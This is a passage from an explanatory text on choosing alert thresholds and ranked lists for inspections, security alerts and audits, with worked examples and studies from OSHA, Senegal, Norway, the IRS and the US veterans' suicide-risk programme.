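An organisation can recalibrate the scores on its own records. It can also ignore the probabilities, compute the net benefit at several thresholds from past cases, and choose the one where it is highest. This requires outcomes only for flagged cases, because the formula uses only true and false positives. An inspectorate that visits only flagged workplaces can therefore compute the net benefit of its alerts, and can test a higher threshold by leaving out the workplaces that score below it. It can't test a lower threshold, because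 nobody has visited the workplaces just below the current one.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested calibration combined with a cost-based threshold on a standard set of network records. They compared escalating at 50%, at an uncalibrated 70%, and at a calibrated 9.1%. They report that the 9.1% rule reduced losses by orders of magnitude. But they measured losses with the same 10-to-1 costs they had used to derive the 9.1% threshold, which strongly favored that rule. They also added a safety rule to escalate uncertain alerts below the threshold, but it can't have made any difference because they defined "uncertain" as a probability between 45% and 55%, well above 9.1%. The test was a simulation without analysts, so it shows little about how a security team would perform.

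### Costs that fall on different people

Either error harms the prostate patient himself, so he and his doctor can weigh one against the other. A needless workplace inspection takes up the employer's morning, while a missed breach endangers the workers. It isn't obvious who should decide how many lost mornings equal one breach, or whether the two should be measured on the same scale.

The profit from true positives and the loss from false ones are also hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that weighs one against the other, and objects that in most applications nobody knows or could measure either. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* argues that only the exchange rate between the two matters, and that researchers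 can estimate it by asking about common medical practice. This seems right, but common practice reflects what doctors accept, and the equivalent for an inspectorate would reflect what inspectors accept, not what employers or workers accept.

People often don't need to agree on how many wasted visits it is worth making to find one serious breach. Anyone who answers between about 3 and 230 should prefer following the inspectorate's alerts to visiting everyone or no one. An employers' association that says 5 and a trade union that says 100 would both use the tool. They would still disagree about the threshold, which would be about 17% for the association and 1% for the union, and calculation can't settle that disagreement.

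Reducing C may be easier than agreeing on its value. HMRC reduced it when it began giving Child Benefit claimants a month's notice. A lower C justifies acting on weaker evidence.

### Costs that rise with the number of alerts

The net benefit formula subtracts the same amount for every false alert, whether it is the tenth that month or the thousandth. In practice, the harm from each extra false alert tends to rise, because inspectors have to give up increasingly useful work to make the visits. If staff can make only a fixed number of visits, the inspectorate needs a ranked list more than a threshold.

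Where staff numbers are flexible, C should include the value of the work that a visit displaces. Suppose that finding a breach is worth 10 and every visit uses resources worth 1, whether or not it finds one, so that B = 9, C = 1 and the cut-off is 10%. If those resources are worth twice as much at busy times, C rises to 2, B falls to 8 and the cut-off rises to 20%. The inspectorate can then raise the threshold until even the lowest-scoring alert is worth a visit.

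Running the tool costs money, so Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test with a perfect tool to find one real case. They divide one by that number and subtract the result from the net benefit. An inspectorate willing to score 1,000 workplaces to find one breach would subtract 0.001 from its net benefit of 0.0106, leaving 0.0096. If gathering the data were so expensive that it was willing to score only 100, it would subtract 0.01, leaving 0.0006.

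The rule also allows only two responses to an alert, acting now or not at all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a third, waiting for a calculated time before acting on a signal. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than common alternatives, including rules that act after a set number of signals. Waiting makes most sense when more evidence will arrive soon and a short delay does little harm, which is often not the case with sepsis.

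### Operators who respond differently at different thresholds

Calculating net benefit from alerts means assuming that operators act on every one. In practice, operators tend to act on a smaller share of alerts when more of them are false, so lowering the threshold can make them miss more real cases.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes a Berlin experiment in which 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. Each student ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. When the alarm went off, the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other evidence. The version with a single, low threshold raised 68 alarms, of which about 29 were real. The students acted on 38 of the 68 on average. Because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones,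 they would have repaired only about 16 of the 30 faulty containers.

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey gave the same task to 60 students and added a version with a higher threshold, at which 69% of alarms were real. Judging by the counts in the earlier experiment, this version would have raised about 34 alarms and missed about seven faulty containers, while the low-threshold version would have missed one. But the students who used the higher threshold missed the fewest faults, because they acted on almost every alarm.

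A threshold's value depends on how many alerts people act on, so it is better to count actions than alerts. If a missed fault were nine times as bad as an unnecessary repair, the low threshold would be worth about 25 caught faults per 100 containers to someone who acted on every alarm, and the high threshold about 22. For students who acted on 38 of the 68 alarms, the low threshold would be worth only 14. An organisation can make the same calculation from its own records of which alerts staff acted on.

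The experiments are weaker evidence against low thresholds than they seem. The students lost two points for either kind of error, so an alarm was worth acting on only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Ignoring the alarms that were right 43% of the time, but not those that were right 69% of the time, may therefore have been good judgement. People who expected a missed fault to be nine times as bad as a false alarm might have acted on more of the 43% alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, came to the opposite conclusion about thresholds. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and they considered higher false-alarm rates justified because systems prone to misses seemed harmful.

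### Graded alerts

A tool can also have several thresholds and show the operator roughly how likely each alert is to be real. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such graded alerts on people doing a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. The alerts could improve performance on both tasks, and they didn't necessarily require more attention.

Wiczorek and colleagues compared their single alarm with two graded versions. All three raised 68 alerts.

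| Version | Alert | Number raised | Share real | Number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the best policy was to act on every alarm and ignore the yellow warnings. Acting on the amber warnings was no better or worse than ignoring them. The students with three levels came close to this policy and made the fewest wrong decisions, mainly because they repaired fewer sound containers. The number of faults missed did not differ significantly between versions.

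In the later experiment, however, the single high threshold beat both graded versions. Ten of the 14 students given three levels ignored most of the lowest warnings, as if the tool had fewer levels. The cost rule would predict this, because the students could only repair a container or leave it, and a choice between two options needs only one cut-off.

Extra levels are more useful when they lead to different actions. Suppose again that correcting a breach is worth 10 and a visit costs 1. The inspectorate could instead send a warning letter, which costs 0.1 and gets three breaches in ten corrected. If p is the probability of a breach, a letter is worthwhile when p is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. A visit is better than a letter when 10p − 1 is greater than 3p − 0.1, which means p is above 12.9%. The inspectorate should write to workplaces between 3.3% and 12.9% and visit those above. Levels can also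 help operators who have evidence of their own, as in Sorkin and colleagues' experiment, because a weak alert may be enough to confirm a suspicion.

### Letting users set the threshold

Operators know things about costs that a designer doesn't, which is a reason to let them set the threshold. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this in experiments with 72 and 57 industrial engineering students. The students used a red or green light to decide whether to discard products, and set the light's threshold themselves. They knew the share of faulty products and the penalty for each error, and could change the threshold after every ten products.

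The students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. In the first experiment, the penalty was 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm in some batches, and the reverse in others, so the threshold should have moved from 29% to 71%. The required likelihood ratio, β, should therefore have risen almost sixfold. The students raised it by a factor of about 1.6 on average, and practice did not bring them close to the right adjustment.

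One group also saw the predictive values for each setting they considered, meaning the chance that a red light was right and the chance that a green one was. Another group saw the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and a third saw neither. The students who saw predictive values lost the fewest points in both experiments, 8.7 per product in the first compared with 11.8 for those with no extra information. They adjusted almost perfectly to changes in the share of faulty products, but hardly at all to changes in the penalties.

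Botzer and colleagues think this is because the students aimed for lights that were right about 95% of the time for one colour and at least 80% for the other. That works tolerably well when 15% or 85% of products are faulty, but it would be a bad policy when real cases are rare. An operator who insists that 80% of alerts be real, when misses are harmful enough to justify a cut-off of 10%, will set a very high threshold and catch few cases. Botzer and colleagues predict the same for faults rarer than 1 in 1,000 but did not test this.

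These errors don't always do much damage. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto and others in which people who adjusted their own thresholds did almost as well as people with an automatic, optimal one, even though about 30% of the adjustments they made were in the wrong direction.

Real operators have a harder task than the students, who learned at once whether each decision was right. In a theoretical analysis, *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) identify two obstacles. The correct setting is hard to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms, and the necessary information is hard to collect. An inspector who follows up 100 alerts a year sees about 75 false ones and none of the breaches that the tool missed, so an inspector relying on experience alone would raise the threshold.

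Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from costs and probabilities and setting them automatically wherever possible. Operators can still help estimate the costs. An inspector can better judge how many wasted visits are justified to find one serious breach than whether the threshold should be 14 or 37.

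## Ranked lists when not every case can be checked

A well-chosen threshold can still produce more alerts than staff can handle. The inspectorate's tool raises 650 alerts, but suppose its inspectors have time for only 200 visits a year. They then need a ranked list to decide which of the flagged workplaces to visit first.

### Yield in the top k and marginal yield

Suppose the 200 serious breaches fall on the list as follows. (This is a new example. In the previous section's, the lowest-scoring alerts held fewer breaches.)

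| Place on the list | Breaches | Yield in this band | Breaches found so far | Yield so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90 | 45% | 90 | 45% |
| 201–400 | 45 | 22.5% | 135 | 33.8% |
| 401–650 | 25 | 10% | 160 | 24.6% |
| 651–10,000 (no alert) | 40 | 0.4% | 200 | 2% |

The yield in the top k is the share of the first k cases on the list that turn out to be real, where k is the number that staff can check. For 200 visits the yield is 45%, or 90 breaches. Inspectors who chose 200 workplaces at random would find about four. Computer scientists call the yield in the top k "precision at k". It equals the positive predictive value when the threshold is the kth score.

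The marginal yield is the share of real cases among the next cases to be checked on the list. If the inspectorate doubles its visits from 200 to 400, the overall yield falls to 33.8%, but inspectors find a breach in only 22.5% of the additional visits. A manager deciding whether to pay for the last 250 visits should consider the 10% yield of those visits, not the 24.6% yield of the whole list.

Yields in the top k are hard to compare between organisations with different capacities. Because there are 200 breaches to find, a perfect tool would reach a yield of 100% with 200 visits but only 20% with 1,000.

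### Where the list and the cost-based threshold agree

If finding a breach is worth 10 times what a visit costs, a visit is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above 10%. The ranked list and the threshold put workplaces in the same order and differ only in where the inspectors stop. Inspectors should stop when their time runs out or when the next workplace's probability of a breach is below 10%, whichever comes first.

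An inspectorate that can make only 200 visits runs out of time before it runs out of visits worth making. One with staff for 2,000 should stop long before it reaches that number, because beyond the 650th place a visit costs 1 and brings in 0.04 on average. The band from 401 to 650 breaks even as a whole, so the visits near its top are probably worth making and those near its bottom are not.

The inspectorate can also use marginal yield to decide how many staff to hire. After the first 200 visits, the next one has a 22.5% chance of finding a breach, so it is worth 2.25 times its cost. This is a good case for hiring until the inspectorate can make about 400 visits, after which it has little reason to expand much further.

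A threshold keeps the standard of evidence constant and lets the workload vary, while a ranked list fixes the workload and lets the standard vary. A security team using a list may therefore investigate a suspicious login on a quiet Sunday but not an identical one on a busy Monday morning. If serious breaches became ten times rarer, the top 200 would still contain 200 workplaces, but only about 11 of them would be in breach. That yield of under 6% would be too low to justify the visits, so an organisation that uses a list should also set a minimum score.

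A ranked list has the practical advantage of needing only the right order, not calibrated probabilities. However, the scores must mean the same thing for every case on the list. If a tool overstates the risk at building sites but not at restaurants, building sites will rank too high.

### A high AUROC and a poor top of the list

AUROC, the chance that a real case ranks above a harmless one, covers the whole list, including the thousands of places that staff never reach. If the breaches are spread evenly within each band of the table, the inspectorate's tool has an AUROC of 0.88. A second tool that spread all 200 breaches evenly through its first 1,500 places would have an AUROC of 0.93, but it would be far worse for an inspectorate that can make only 200 visits.

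| Visits | Breaches found with the first tool (AUROC 0.88) | Breaches found with the second tool (AUROC 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 27 |
| 650 | 160 | 87 |
| 1,500 | 164 | 200 |

The second tool is the better choice only for an inspectorate that can make more than about 1,200 visits.

The first tool has the lower AUROC because of the 40 breaches it failed to flag. Multiplying one minus the AUROC by the number of harmless cases gives the average number of harmless cases ranked above a real one, which is about 1,140 for the first tool and 650 for the second. The 40 unflagged breaches have an average of over 5,000 harmless workplaces ranked above them, and they account for 90% of the gap between the first tool's AUROC and a perfect 1. But inspectors with 200 visits would miss these breaches even if the tool ranked them 1,000th instead of 5,000th.

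Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. It is the average of the yields measured from the top of the list down to each real case. The first tool scores about 0.33 and the second 0.13. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recommend looking at average precision when analysts can review only a small fraction of alerts. An organisation that knows its capacity can instead compare tools by their yield in the top k, provided it knows the outcomes of the cases each tool would have put there.

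### Ranking security alerts

Uetz and colleagues studied risk-based alerting, which security teams have used since about 2018. It adds up possible signs of an attack for each machine or user and notifies an analyst when the total passes a threshold. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day could mean that someone has broken in and is copying data. Practitioners have reported large gains, such as an 80% cut in the number of alerts, but nobody had tested the method systematically before this study.

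Uetz and colleagues turned it into a ranking, because thresholds that people set by hand usually produce too many or too few notifications. Analysts would start with the highest score and continue until they ran out of time. The score combines five signs:

- the severity level that the author of the detection rule assigned
- many alerts on one machine within a minute
- many different types of alert on one machine within an hour
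- a type of alert that seldom occurs
- alerts that do not recur at regular intervals

The score was tested on eight sets of labelled alerts, ranging from 170 alerts to about 23,000. The weights for each dataset were set using the other seven, so that the score was not tested on the data that had shaped it. The mean AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ordering alerts by severity alone. The variety of alerts within an hour contributed most to this result and reached 0.87 on its own. Rarity and irregular timing, each used alone, did no better than chance.

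Some teams can review only a tenth of their alerts. In the dataset where attacks were rarest, with 44 true alerts among 9,186, the top tenth of the ranked list held 43 of them. Ordering by severity would have put about 29 there. In another dataset, the top tenth held 50 of 51 true alerts, compared with about eight when ordered by severity.

Even so, the top tenth of the first dataset is about 919 alerts, so more than 95% of what the analysts reviewed would be false, despite the ranking's AUROC of 0.99 for that dataset. Reviewing only that tenth is still a great improvement, because it saves analysts from reading some 8,300 alerts and misses only one true one.

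The figure of 0.92 also depends on later information. The method uses what happened both before and after an alert to score it, so with a one-hour window the score is ready half an hour after the alert. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity. They call the loss manageable, and the results on the separate datasets partly support this. In the four datasets that span several days, this real-time version did at least as well as severity, though its AUROC in the longest was only 0.60. In the four that last under two hours, it did worse than severity, perhaps because it had so little history to use.

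Only one of the eight datasets contains ordinary activity from a real company, and its attack was simulated, as in the others. The method ranked the alerts in that dataset almost perfectly, even in real time. No analysts took part, so the study measures only the order of the alerts, not what people would do with them. Uetz and colleagues point out that analysts who distrust the ranking might keep checking the low-ranked alerts, which would reduce the benefit.

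### Ranking by risk or by the good a check does

A list sorted by risk puts the cases most likely to have a problem first, but these are not always the cases where a check does the most good. Suppose one workplace has a 45% chance of being in breach, but its owner corrects only one in five of the breaches that inspectors find. Another has a 25% chance, and its owner corrects every breach they find. If a corrected breach is worth 10 and a visit costs 1, visiting the first workplace loses 0.1 on average and visiting the second gains 1.5.

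In general, the list should rank cases by the expected gain from acting on each one, p × B − (1 − p) × C, where p, B and C can differ from case to case. If B and C are the same for every case, ranking by p gives the same order.

When checks take different amounts of time, ranking by gain per hour is roughly right. Four one-hour visits, each with a 22.5% chance of finding a breach, would find 0.9 breaches on average, twice as many as one four-hour visit with a 45% chance. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes equally long to check, but acknowledge that this may be too simple.

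The best evidence on this choice comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measured the effect of inspections using a programme in which OSHA had allocated some of them at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a 9% reduction.

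Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. It could have prevented up to twice as many as it did by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries, whether or not an inspection would help, could have prevented nearly as many. They value either approach at up to $850 million over the decade they examined.

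The two lists probably did about equally well because places with many injuries also have many to prevent. A 9% fall prevents 2.4 serious injuries at a workplace with the average of about 27, and would prevent 4.5 at one with 50. Unless the percentage varies a great deal between workplaces, ranking them by expected injuries will give nearly the same order as ranking them by injuries prevented. Ranking by expected injuries is also easier, because an agency can predict injuries from its ordinary records but needs something like a randomised programme to learn which employers respond to a visit. The result may not carry over to hospitals, where doctors may already be treating the patients with the highest scores.

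OSHA, like many regulators, had tended to choose workplaces with high past injury rates. In The Regulatory Review, Johnson, Levine and Toffel argue that a bad record doesn't show that a workplace is dangerous today. A small firm can reach the top of a list based on past injury rates after one unlucky year. They compare OSHA's actual choices with a reconstruction of what better choices would have achieved, so their comparison doesn't show how inspectors would respond to the new list.

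A list can also rank cases by the wrong kind of risk. In one Indian state, machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, which exist only on paper, but this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. According to the International Growth Centre, the models were trained on proxies for fraud that did not match the violations officials could legally act on.

### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

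Tax inspectors in Senegal chose audits better than a scoring rule did in a field experiment covering the country's annual audit programme. Inspectors chose half of the audits and the rule selected the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits the rule selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

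Other versions of the paper give different figures. Bachas and colleagues put the gaps at 18 points and 89% in a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, as does an older copy of the World Bank abstract. The lower figures, which appear to be the latest, are in the World Bank's 2026 record of the study's data and code, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the work for the Bank. They reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. None of the abstracts explains the change.

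An early version, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), found a much smaller gap. Inspectors were only four points less likely to start an audit that the rule had chosen, and there was no statistically significant difference in the payments they demanded. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer still described the amounts of evasion as similar and the rule's audits as faster and less demanding of staff. The size of the rule's disadvantage is uncertain, but in every version inspectors were less willing to carry out the rule's audits, and the rule did not detect more evasion.

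The rule was a transparent formula, not a machine-learning model. It flagged contradictions between a firm's tax returns and other records, such as customs data and government payments, as well as figures that were unusual among similar firms, and then ranked firms within comparable groups. The team chose a formula partly so that inspectors could understand it and partly because they had few past audit results to train a model on. Bachas and colleagues later estimated that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

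Missing data seems to have been a more serious problem. Outside records were available for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 analysis, the rule was more likely than the inspectors to find evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. Inspectors also chose firms with revenues 50–80% larger on average. That helps if the aim is to recover the most money, since a moderate chance of evasion at a large firm can be worth more than a high chance at a small one.

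Each side filled half the programme, so the experiment compares only their best picks. If the inspectors had chosen all the audits, they would have had to go further down their list, and the extra audits would probably have yielded less than the ones they did choose. Giving a few audits to a rule could therefore be worthwhile even if the rule does worse on average, as long as its best cases yield more than the inspectors' weakest ones.

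Algorithms can also outperform officials in Senegal. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) ran an experiment on property tax in the capital, Dakar, and compared both methods with valuations by professional assessors. The algorithm was considerably more accurate than officials using their discretion, and it treated owners more equally. A likely reason is that the city had just completed a digital property census, whereas the audit rule had little information about most firms.

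### Lists that staff do not carry out

A list yields fewer real cases if staff don't work through all of it. If the inspectors visit only 160 of the top 200 workplaces and skip the other 40 haphazardly, they will find about 72 breaches instead of 90. The yield per visit is still 45%, so an organisation that monitors only completed visits won't notice the loss. It should also track the number of real cases found per case listed.

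IGC regards the failure to carry out the rule's audits as the main bottleneck in Senegal, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the 2022 analysis, even the rule's audits that did begin were five points less likely to uncover evasion than those the inspectors had chosen. Low effort may explain part of that gap too, because the experiment left inspectors' pay and careers unchanged and they were free to work harder on their own cases. According to Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract, observable differences between the firms cannot explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the rule's audits. The inspectors may have had good reasons that the data did not record. A later section discusses whether such knowledge justifies departing from a list.

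Telling inspectors why a case is on the list seems to help a little. For some desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, Bachas and colleagues gave inspectors the main risks the score had detected and the outside data on the firm. Inspectors were more likely to start these audits, but the audits did not recover significantly more.

Suggested deadlines may also help. In an experiment on environmental enforcement in Peru, they raised the share of cases finished on time by about four percentage points (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026). Having software assign cases to staff, instead of managers, lowered that share by five points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. An organisation can therefore use a model to rank the cases and have a manager assign them.

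### The US veterans' suicide-risk list

When real cases are extremely rare, they make up only a tiny share of even a very good ranked list. Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national REACH VET programme has listed each month the 0.1% of the department's patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator at each hospital passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review their care and contact them.

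When McCarthy and colleagues tested a forerunner of the model in 2015, the suicide rate in the top 0.1% of patients was about 30 times the average. The average is roughly 40 deaths per 100,000 patients a year, or between three and four a month. Thirty times that is about one death a month for every 1,000 patients on the list, so the yield in the top k is about 0.1%, compared with 45% for the inspectorate.

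Each month's list misses about 97% of the patients who die by suicide that month, because a group that makes up 0.1% of patients and has 30 times the average rate accounts for only about 3% of suicides. A longer list would include more of the patients who die by suicide, but fewer for each patient added. In the 2015 test, the top 1% of patients had about 12 times the average rate, so a list ten times as long would include about 12% of suicides, four times as many.

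Such a low yield can be acceptable when the action is mild, as it is here. A review of a patient's care and a phone call cost little, and they may help people who would never have attempted suicide. The same yield could not justify detaining anyone in hospital. In a 2021 evaluation, McCarthy and colleagues compared listed patients with patients just below the cut-off, before and after the programme began. The programme was associated with more outpatient appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with a significant change in deaths. Because deaths are so rare, even a worthwhile reduction would be hard to detect.

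### Cases that never reach the top

In the inspectorate example, 110 of the 200 breaches lie outside the top 200. This is unavoidable in any one year, but it gets worse if the same workplaces go uninspected every year. A workplace that always ranks around 500th has a real chance of being in breach but will never be inspected, and its owner may eventually notice this.

The inspectorate can prevent this by raising a workplace's score for every year since its last visit, so that the workplace eventually reaches the top of the list. Near the cut-off, this only slightly reduces the number of breaches found, because workplaces there have similar risks. If inspectors visit workplaces with a 20% risk instead of ones with a 25% risk, they find on average one fewer breach for every 20 visits.

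In security centres, higher-ranked alerts arrive all day, so an older one that ranks just too low for review may wait until the attack is over. A time limit on waiting would help, but an analyst who reviews an old alert leaves a higher-ranked one for later. Attackers can also try to stay low on the list. Uetz and colleagues suggest that attackers could space out their steps so that the alerts don't look connected, or launch a conspicuous attack elsewhere to distract analysts. They add that a decoy would work just as well without the ranking, and that spacing out steps is harder than it sounds because a single step often triggers several detection rules.

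Some cases rank low only because the organisation knows little about them. If a firm appears in no customs or procurement records, for example, a scoring rule cannot use those records to check its tax return. Inspectors who visit only the firms at the top of the list will not find out how many such firms are evading tax, which is one reason to choose some inspections at random.

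## Random inspection alongside the list

Random inspection means drawing some cases by lot and checking them whatever their score. These checks can measure how common real cases are, find cases the tool missed, stop a model from learning only from cases it selected, and deter people who expect a low score. These four arguments rest on different premises, so an organisation can accept one and reject the others.

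### Selective labels

Suppose the inspectorate visits all 650 flagged workplaces and no others, and finds serious breaches at 160 of them. It then knows that the tool's positive predictive value is 24.6%. It does not know the tool's sensitivity, which also depends on how many of the 9,350 unflagged workplaces are in serious breach. The sensitivity could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all of them are, to 100%, if none are. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because nobody has counted the harmless workplaces.

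Researchers call this problem selective labels. The label is the true status of a case, and the organisation learns it only for cases someone chose to check.

When real cases are rare, the sensitivity is more uncertain than the false-positive rate. If the inspectorate is confident that at most 300 unflagged workplaces are in breach, the false-positive rate must be between 5.0% and 5.1%, since 300 is a small part of nearly 10,000, but the sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

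Selective labels can also distort a model's scores. Suppose inspectors visit small workshops only after a tip-off, and the tip-offs are usually right. Most of the small workshops in the inspection records will have been in breach, and a model trained on those records will give a high score to every small workshop, including those nobody has complained about. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues describe the same risk for tax audits, where officials may act on information that the data do not contain.

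Hospitals mostly avoid the problem, because staff eventually learn which unflagged patients developed sepsis. They have a milder version when an alert leads to early treatment that prevents the illness, because the alert then looks false. Tax evasion and unsafe machinery can stay hidden for years if nobody checks.

### Measuring what the tool misses

To estimate the tool's sensitivity, the inspectorate could visit 300 of the 9,350 unflagged workplaces, chosen at random. Even if none of the 300 is in breach, some of the others may be. If 1% of the 9,350 were in breach, 300 visits would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding none. By the rule of three, if n random checks find no real cases, the true rate is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, so up to about 94 unflagged workplaces could still be in breach, and the tool's sensitivity would be at least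 160/254, or 63%.

In the example, 40 of the unflagged workplaces are in breach. On average, 300 random visits would find 1.3 of them, and about 28% of the time they would find none. Each breach found at random represents about 31 workplaces (9,350/300), so the inspectorate would estimate a total of 160 breaches if the random visits found none, 191 if they found one and 222 if they found two. The true total is 200. A more precise estimate would require many more random visits, about 3,700 to find 16 of the missed breaches.

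The method assumes that inspectors carry out every randomly drawn visit and that each visit reveals the truth. The second assumption is hard to meet. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year almost line by line, and still adjusts the results for evasion that auditors find hard to detect. Random audits of firms in Pakistan have produced very different base rates. *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024) cites a finding that 80% of audited firms were evading tax, while *A Bird in the Hand* (Best, Shah and Waseem) puts the share at almost one-third. The second figure covers only firms filing value-added tax, and the two may also be based on different definitions of evasion.

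When real cases are extremely rare, a random sample small enough to review won't reveal much about them. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, 20 log records in a million belonged to an intrusion, so an analyst would have to read about 50,000 random records to find one. A security team would do better to stage its own attacks and count how many the software detects, although this tests only the kinds of attack the team has thought of.

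### Finding missed cases

Random checks of unflagged cases are a very inefficient way to catch offenders. Inspectors would need about 234 visits to find each breach. If finding a breach is worth 10 and a visit costs 1, then 300 random visits cost 300 and find breaches worth about 13. The shortfall equals the value of finding about 29 breaches.

So the argument works only if finding one missed case leads inspectors to others. Suppose a random visit uncovers a serious fire risk at a warehouse that charges electric scooters, a business too new to appear in the inspectorate's records. The inspectorate can then look for similar warehouses, and may find many more breaches than the random visits did. The IRS uses its random audits partly to identify new kinds of non-compliance. If the missed breaches have nothing in common, finding one of them helps only the people who work at that site.

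### Models that learn from their own choices

In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed how a model can reinforce its own early choices. They studied predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to the districts where police have recorded the most crime. Officers find crime where they patrol, so the software uses their new records to send still more patrols to the same districts. Ensign and colleagues called this a runaway feedback loop.

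Researchers have modelled the feedback loop between patrols and crime records as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. A ball drawn at random decides where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If crime is equally common in both districts, the split of patrols settles at a level set by the starting records and early random draws. If crime is even slightly more common in one district, that district eventually gets almost all the patrols. One remedy is to give less weight to crimes that police find in places they patrol more often. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

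An agency that learns from rates instead of counts can avoid this version of the loop. Suppose inspectors find six breaches in 60 visits to one town and four in 40 visits to another. A model trained on the counts would favour the first town, but the rate is 10% in both. To calculate rates, the agency must record the visits that found nothing, which police patrols seldom do. Even then, it has no rate for a town or a type of business that inspectors never visit, and it can get one only through some kind of exploration.

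#### Training on random audits in Norway

The Norwegian Tax Administration trained a model on random audits from the start. In 2013 the agency audited a random 15,000 of the 300,000 to 350,000 or so taxpayers who had claimed large deductions. The resulting model used about 50 characteristics to predict whether a taxpayer's deductions would need correcting. In 2014 the agency audited the roughly 6,500 people who scored above a threshold. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, report that 20.4% of the random group had their deductions corrected, compared with 63.0% of those just above the threshold.

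A model trained on ordinary audits might have had a similar success rate, but Norway did not build one to compare. The random audits did, however, include people with low scores, so Løyland and colleagues could estimate whether lowering the threshold would be worthwhile.

| Risk score | Expected extra tax per audit (Norwegian kroner) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 512 |
| 0.4 | 2,131 |
| 0.6 | 3,895 |
| 0.8 | 5,709 |

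These amounts include the extra tax people paid in the two years after an audit. An audit cost about 1,330 kroner, so it broke even at a score between 0.2 and 0.4, while the actual threshold was above 0.8. Løyland and colleagues conclude that, on a simple comparison of revenue and cost, the agency should audit many more people. The comparison leaves out the burden on taxpayers. It also doesn't cover taxpayers with small deductions, because the agency did not include them in the draw.

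#### How much randomness a model needs

Henderson and colleagues tested the feedback argument with IRS random-audit records from 2006 to 2014, which gave the true result for every return. In each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average under-reported tax across the whole pool. The team repeated the simulation 20 times.

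| How the 600 audits were chosen | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same, with the estimate based on the random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| By lottery, with better odds for higher predictions | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
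| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is how much the estimates varied between repetitions (their standard deviation). In the first two rows, the model estimated the average by predicting the result for every return in the pool.

Choosing only the highest predictions found the most tax, although its lead over the next three rows was within the margin of error. If the feedback argument were right about revenue, this method should have lost the tax authority money over time. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the method still tried enough different cases because the model made mistakes and the mix of returns changed. It did much worse at estimating how much tax was missing overall, and replacing 10% of its choices with random ones cut the bias in that estimate by more than half.

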